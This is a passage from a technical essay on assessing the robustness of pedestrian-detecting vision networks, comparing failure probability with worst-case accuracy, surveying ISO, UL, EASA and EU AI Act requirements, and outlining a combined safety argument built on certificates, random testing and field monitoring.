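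The pedestrian row assumes that 2% of images show pedestrians. B's errors make up 0.1% of all images, so it fails on 5% of those with pedestrians. On a motorway where only one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian, B could miss every one and still have a worst-case accuracy of 99.9%. If B's errors were all on images of empty sky, B would cause no harm from perturbations in the set and would be the safer network. Worst-case accuracy counts all images equally, so it needs a correction for severity, just as failure probability does.

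The two failure rates also depend on different assumptions. B's rate depends on the operational profile and not on the perturbation distribution, because each image fails under all perturbations or none. A's rate is the same for every image, so it depends on the perturbation distribution instead. That distribution would have to understate the probability of A's failures by a factor of a million for A to be as bad as B.

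B's failures are much easier to find than A's. A sample of 3,000 images has a 95% chance of including at least one on which B fails whatever the perturbation, and even with no change if the set includes the original image. Random testing would need three billion draws to have the same chance of finding one of A's failures. A developer who tested both networks for an afternoon would discover B's weakness and might be able to repair it, but A's results would look the same as those of a network that never fails.

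### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262 (2018), the main standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, separates random hardware failures from design faults. For the most critical functions, it sets a target of fewer than 10^−8 random hardware failures per hour that could violate a safety goal. It sets no such target for software but requires developers to justify how they design, implement and test it. A network's wrong answers are not hardware failures, so the hourly target doesn't apply to them.

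ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, for example when a camera misses a pedestrian in fog. It requires developers to define when the remaining risk is acceptable and to set targets for the tests meant to show that it is. Developers can express the criterion as a rate of harm derived from accident statistics, so the standard fits the argument for failure probability better than the one for the worst case.

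ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which is specific to AI in road vehicles, requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle and support them with an assurance argument. UL 4600 (2023), a standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a structured safety argument, along with indicators that show during operation whether the argument's claims still hold. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

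The ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks in general, defines robustness as the ability of a system "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This definition mixes the two quantities, because a level of performance is usually an average while "any circumstances" suggests the worst case. In the series' 2021 overview, statistical methods check whether a measure reaches a target, such as a permitted number of defective units, and formal methods check whether a property provably holds throughout a domain.

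The second part, published by ISO/IEC in 2023, requires a domain described by clearly defined attributes and recommends that robustness specifications set limits on those attributes. It states that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that proving it requires formal analysis.

The December 2025 draft of the third part (ISO/IEC, 2025) adopts the argument for failure probability in one of several alternative methods. This method requires the developer to choose a critical probability before the test, based on the task and its context. The network counts as robust if its probability of violating the property is below that value. The draft cites Webb and colleagues and the Last Particle paper as examples.

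The clause on this method doesn't specify a confidence level, which is a serious omission because testers can only estimate the true failure probability, and their estimate may be too low. Elsewhere, the draft requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations, which would help expose failures like those Engstrom and colleagues found only when shifts and rotations occurred together. For adversarial robustness, it suggests measuring the error rate under gradient searches with a fixed maximum change, which gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

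EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance develops learning assurance, a set of checks on how developers collect data and train and verify a network. Applicants define the operating domain as a bounded set, using parameters and their ranges. They also provide a statistical bound on how much performance may drop on new data, and test the trained network's stability and robustness.

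The EU AI Act is less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples. This division resembles Zhao's distinction between safety and security, but the Act doesn't assign a measure to either.

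In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret both requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. Tamponi and colleagues note that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is the second premise of the argument for failure probability. But they point out that Article 15 gives no metrics or acceptable limits. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with more specific ones for each field of use.

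European standards bodies are drafting the details in separate documents. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft on accuracy and robustness, and CEN's *prEN 18282* covers cybersecurity and went out for comment in May 2026. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU approval rules, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they add AI rules to them.

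| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A probability for random hardware failures, neither for software |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable remaining risk, which can be a probability |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Neither in itself; the developer derives the requirements |
| UL 4600 | Neither in itself; the developer chooses and justifies the claims |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A bounded set |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | A probability below a chosen limit, as one of several methods |
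| EASA guidance, Issue 2 | A bounded operating domain and a statistical bound on performance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Neither |

None of these documents requires a vision network to work correctly under every possible perturbation. Developers can therefore use both quantities in a safety argument, as long as they explain what each one supports.

### A combined argument

A delivery vehicle, for example, might use a camera to recognise pedestrians. The camera's bracket lets it tilt by up to 10 degrees either way, and noise and fog also affect the picture. Tilt has one parameter and noise has thousands, so a verifier can cover every tilt, but the tester has to sample the noise. Certificates for tilt alone would not be enough, because in use the camera is tilted and noisy at once.

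The tester can solve this by drawing an image x from the operational profile and a setting z of noise and fog from the perturbation distribution. With both fixed, the verifier then checks every tilt θ. This estimates

h = P( f gives a wrong answer for at least one tilt θ up to 10 degrees ),

with x and z drawn at random. The quantity h is random over images, noise and fog, but worst-case over tilt. It is never lower than the mean failure probability and never higher than the worst-case failure rate over all three perturbations together.

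Suppose the verifier certifies 97,000 of 100,000 such draws, and the network is also right at one random tilt for each of the other 3,000. The tester can then state two upper limits on the failure probability, each with 95% confidence. The limit is 3 in 100,000 if tilts follow the assumed distribution. It is about 3.1% for any distribution of tilts up to 10 degrees, because failures can occur only in the uncertified cases.

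Random draws alone would have given the first limit. The certificates add the second, which holds even if the bracket loosens over the years and large tilts become common, or if the camera stays at the same bad tilt for months. But 3.1% is a weak limit, and published results are weaker. Super-DeepG left 35% of CIFAR-10 pictures uncertified for rotations of up to 10 degrees, even without noise or fog.

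The complete argument needs further claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The tests represent the images and conditions of use, apart from a stated small share. | Field records, with a confidence limit on how often conditions fall outside the tested range |
| 2. The tested network behaves like the one in the vehicle. | Repeated tests on the vehicle's own hardware |
| 3. Perturbations with few parameters cause no failure in a stated share of cases. | Certificates, or a check of every setting if the list is finite |
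| 4. The failure probability under all perturbations together is below a stated limit. | Independent random draws and an exact upper confidence limit |
| 5. Developers have repaired the faults they know of, or shown that the risk from them is acceptable. | Gradient search, grids and splitting, with fresh random draws after each repair |
| 6. Nobody can choose the perturbations, or other defences protect the vehicle. | A security analysis |
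| 7. The remaining failures cause an acceptable amount of harm. | An analysis of how long failures last, what other sensors detect and how severe the outcomes are |
| 8. The first claim stays true. | Monitoring, with limits that trigger a new assessment |

A certificate for a network doesn't automatically cover a version that stores the network's numbers with fewer digits. Developers often make this change so the network runs faster in a vehicle, and according to ISO/IEC's draft, such changes can affect robustness.

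Search supports the fifth claim because a failing picture is useful whatever its probability. Developers can train on it, or have the vehicle slow down when it detects a similar picture. The failing pictures that splitting collects can be used the same way. Its probability estimates are less suitable as the main evidence for the fourth claim, because a run can miss the main failure region without anyone noticing. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* includes a claim that an analysis has found no unknown weaknesses in the track detector. An analysis can support that claim about what it found, but it can't show that no weaknesses remain.

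For the seventh claim, the developer can treat each encounter with a pedestrian as a demand on the system. If one perturbation lasts for the whole encounter and the 100,000 draws represent such encounters, the probability of failure on demand is below 3 in 100,000. A vehicle that meets 20 pedestrians an hour would then miss fewer than one pedestrian per 1,700 hours of driving, approximately. A miss every 1,700 hours is far too often if every miss causes a death, so the argument also depends on low speed, a second type of sensor or both.

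The first claim is the weakest, because the others can all be correct for conditions that differ from those on the road. Suppose a new lens coating produces a haze in low sunlight, and the perturbation set doesn't include that haze. The certificates don't cover it, and neither the random draws nor a search limited to that set would have found it.

Monitoring gives only partial protection. ISO/IEC's draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and apply the same limits as before release, and to do so more often for riskier uses. But a tilt sensor doesn't detect haze, and the camera's pictures arrive without correct labels. A disagreement between the camera and radar may reveal the problem, but only after a vehicle has encountered it. If the haze occurs on one trip in 10,000, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day will encounter it about once a day, while a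 single test vehicle making ten trips a day will take nearly three years on average. Starting with a small fleet therefore limits the harm from an unforeseen condition but delays its discovery.
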